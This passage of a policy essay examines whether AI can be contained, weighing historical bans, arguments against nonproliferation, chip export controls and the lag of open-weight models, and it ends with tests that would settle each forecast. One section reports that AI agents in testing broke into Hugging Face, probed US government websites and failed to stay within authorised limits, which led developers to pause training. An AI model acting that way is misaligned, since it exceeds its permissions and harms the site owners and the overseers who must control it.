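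Suleyman's examples of failed control are weaker than they look. He says that the Ottoman Empire tried to ban the printing press. The historian Kathryn Schwartz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), argues that the surviving sources do not support this. She found two decrees about printing, one from 1588 that protected Europeans who sold Arabic books in the empire and one from 1727 that authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika to print in Istanbul. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the supposed bans of 1485 and 1515 unfounded. If there was no ban, the case counts against Suleyman's law, because Ottoman Muslims went without presses of their own for more than 250 years although nobody had forbidden them.

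Suleyman also says that Elizabeth I tried to stop the spread of knitting machines. In the usual version of the story, she refused to grant a patent to the inventor, William Lee. But a patent would have given Lee the sole right to his machine, so her refusal left everyone else free to copy it.

According to SuperSummary, the book treats nuclear weapons as the only technology that people have contained, and only partly. But Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the same book, mentions the ban on CFCs, which has worked better than nuclear control. He attributes the ban partly to cheaper and safer alternatives, although most were not yet on sale when governments agreed to the first cuts.

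The excerpt lists nine questions for judging whether people can contain a technology. AI does badly on most of them, since it is general-purpose, mostly software, getting cheaper and strategically valuable. It does better on resource constraints, because making chips requires specialised machines and knowledge that few companies have. Suleyman thinks this will help in the near term. He also insists that containment "must be possible" and ends the book with ten steps towards it, so his forecast, which has no deadline, is closer to a warning than to a claim that policy is futile.

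### The case against nonproliferation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a narrower and stronger argument in 2025. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responded to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding the models' files and building safeguards into the models.

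Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Frontier models cost more to train every year. A fixed capability may be very expensive to achieve at first, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. If the first model to reach some dangerous level cost $100 million to train, and the cost of reaching that level fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four. A government that began by watching a few large data centres would eventually have to watch thousands of small ones.

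She compares this to an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect. As she says, nuclear technology has not developed that way, though enrichment did become easier to hide when centrifuges replaced much larger plants.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use it to strengthen computer networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, and she supports modest delays that lengthen it. Her argument does not cover the danger that AI systems escape human control. She thinks chip controls are much more realistic as a way to limit who can train frontier models.

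*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, goes further and calls nonproliferation "infeasible to enforce". They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, that states and rich organisations can easily afford the training, and that criminals will ignore licences. They also consider control fragile, because one leaked model could defeat it and because a market with few models would leave many products with the same flaws. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the harm when dangerous capabilities spread.

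*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites encryption and nuclear weapons. It correctly says that the American government gave up most of its limits on encryption, but it gives the courts more credit than the timing supports. Its claim that the nuclear regime did not have to be rebuilt every few years is doubtful, given the export rules and sanctions laws that followed India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

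Their third precedent is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. This is a fair example of lawmakers deciding that a broad ban on information would restrict liberty too much, but it does not show that such a ban would have failed.

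Others make the claim less carefully. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that export controls "can't keep up" with something so easy to copy. *You Can't Export Control the Future* (International Center for Law & Economics) recommends putting more effort into hardening the systems that attackers target. *The Perils of Pausing AI* (Washington Free Beacon) argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "didn't stop the spread of nukes" and that a treaty would not restrain AI either. But only four states have built their first nuclear weapon since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

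Forecasters' interests matter here, as they did with Grove. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. According to Leach, participants portrayed other ways of governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor don't have the industry's commercial stake.

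### Precedents for restraint

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because they expect it to kill everyone. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply to the objection that bans never work. Their main precedent is nuclear fission, where no private company may enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. They also cite the regulation of drugs, housing, broadcasting and hairdressing, for which every American state requires a license.

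These examples show that governments can slow an industry down, but most do not show that governments can stop a technology. Licensing, for example, has not stopped people from cutting hair. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the United States "essentially destroyed" its nuclear power industry through regulation, but reactors have supplied about a fifth of American electricity since the late 1980s.

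As a precedent for states that might refuse to join a ban, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites North Korea, which has nuclear weapons but has not used them because everyone would lose. But North Korea did build the weapons, and a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent building. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that building a superintelligence is like using the bomb, because it would kill its makers too. A government that agreed would have no reason to build one, but the precedent doesn't help with a government that doubts the danger.

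Not all supporters of a treaty claim that it would be ordinary. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, cites the nuclear treaty, the two weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol only as evidence that states have done similar things to some extent.

In "Muddling Along", an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger argues that a ban would not require a world police state, as some of its critics fear. He asks the reader to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no new nuclear power plant would be built in the United States until 2023. That person might have expected a war or a dictatorship, but the cause was mostly regulation, and the rest of the economy kept growing. The claim that no plants were built is wrong as worded, because dozens of American reactors already under construction opened after 1978, and Heninger concedes in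 a footnote that his dates are "not quite fair". But utilities did start almost no new reactors for decades.

His claim that only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently is also questionable. British scientists worked on the American bomb, and South Africa developed its own way of enriching uranium. He is more careful about how long restraint can last. Most of his examples lasted about fifty years, and he says they are much weaker evidence about a thousand-year pause.

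Heninger admits that AI differs from his examples because researchers can work from anywhere, finished systems are easy to send, and the economic rewards could be huge. But he points out that at some stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. He also expects progress in algorithms to slow during a long pause, as money and talent go elsewhere. If he is right, the costs Toner describes would fall more slowly without the race.

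### Whether dangerous capabilities will reach everyone

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly wrote that the gap between the frontier and what the public can get is "at most a few months". Both estimates support the forecast. Open-weight models used to take longer to catch up. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Meta's Llama 3.1, the first open-weight model that roughly matched it, came out in July 2024.

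Even if the average lag is only four months, some dangerous capabilities may take longer to reach everyone. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, and Toner estimates that it often takes a couple of years before a high-end gaming chip can do what once needed a world-class cluster. A model's general ability may also be a poor guide to a particular danger. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

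The lag also depends on a few companies choosing to publish their models. Governments have hardly tried to stop them, so the spread so far does not show whether a ban on publication would fail.

If the four-month estimate is right, it is also a problem for Toner's argument, because few hospitals or power companies could overhaul their security in that time and nobody could develop a universal flu vaccine. She accepts that the buffer might be too short. Although a short lag makes permanent control less plausible, extra months of delay become more valuable to the people who have to prepare.

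### Whether any developer will hold back

Two leading American developers paused some of their AI training in August and September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

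OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September but restricted its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month it paused training of its latest models again, after its agents had probed American government websites. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

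Its competitors kept going. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first. So the forecast that no developer would hold back while rivals continued was wrong as worded.

The August pauses lasted only weeks, so they don't refute a weaker forecast, that no developer will hold back long enough to lose its place to competitors. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or regulation. The pauses were real, but they are therefore little evidence of what a company would do if the danger were still theoretical and its own systems had not misbehaved.

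### Whether governments can control chips

Training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so they are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022. The tightest bottleneck is the supply of extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government blocked their export to China in 2019.

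The restrictions have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smugglers do get round the rules. In one large case, American prosecutors said in December 2025 that a network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, far too few for a frontier cluster, though nobody knows how many such networks there are.

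The US government has also chosen to loosen the controls. That same month President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Yet in its August 2026 sales forecast Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates* (2026). It is unclear from the forecast how much of this was due to American rules and how much to the Chinese government's wish for its companies to buy Chinese chips.

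Chinese companies have meanwhile built many of the best open-weight models, so the controls have not kept them far behind. Without the controls they might have caught up by now, but there is no way to know. Governments can restrict chips, but it is still unclear whether they can do so for long enough to matter, and China is trying to remove the bottleneck. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

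### Training a model and copying one

The seven conditions from the earlier technologies lead to different conclusions about training a frontier model and about copying a finished model whose files are public.

| Condition | Training a frontier model | Copying a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable bottleneck | Yes: advanced chips in large data centres | No |
| Weak demand | No | No |
| Acceptable substitute | Partly: older models | Partly: paid access to closed models |
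| Few producers | Yes | No: anyone with the files can share them |
| Hard to copy | Partly: the methods are known but the cost is high | No |
| Norm backed by penalties | Weak: mostly voluntary promises | Hardly any |
| Powerful state able to enforce | Partly: the United States over its own companies and chip suppliers, but not over China | No |

Copying a published model is about as hard to control as copying encryption software was in the 1990s. Training a model is more like making plutonium, except that far more governments and companies want the result. A closed model falls between the two. Its developer can protect the files, but a thief needs to succeed only once, and rivals can train their own models on its answers without stealing the files. The decision to publish therefore matters a great deal, because it makes copying much harder to control and nobody can reverse it.

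### What would settle the open forecasts

None of these forecasts had a deadline, so the tests below are an attempt to set one. The hacking test uses GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI withheld the model's hacking ability from the public. If open-weight models lag by four months, an equivalent would arrive in about January 2027, and the test allows almost a year more.

| Forecast | December 2026 | Observation that would settle it |
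|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities will reach everyone | Open | For hacking: it comes true if independent testers find, by the end of 2027, an open-weight model that matches Astra's restricted abilities and runs on a computer costing under $10,000. If they find none, rapid spread has failed for this capability. |
| No developer will hold back while rivals continue | Failed | OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release in 2026 |
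| No developer will hold back long enough to lose its place | Open | It fails if, by the end of 2028, a leading developer stops training more capable models for six months while a rival releases one. |
| Governments cannot control advanced chips for long | Open | It comes true if, by the end of 2030, Chinese factories mass-produce chips equal to Nvidia's best of 2026 on Chinese machines, or smugglers supply enough for a frontier cluster. |

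If the United States lifts its chip controls before 2030, the chip test will leave the forecast unresolved, because lifting controls doesn't show that control is impossible.
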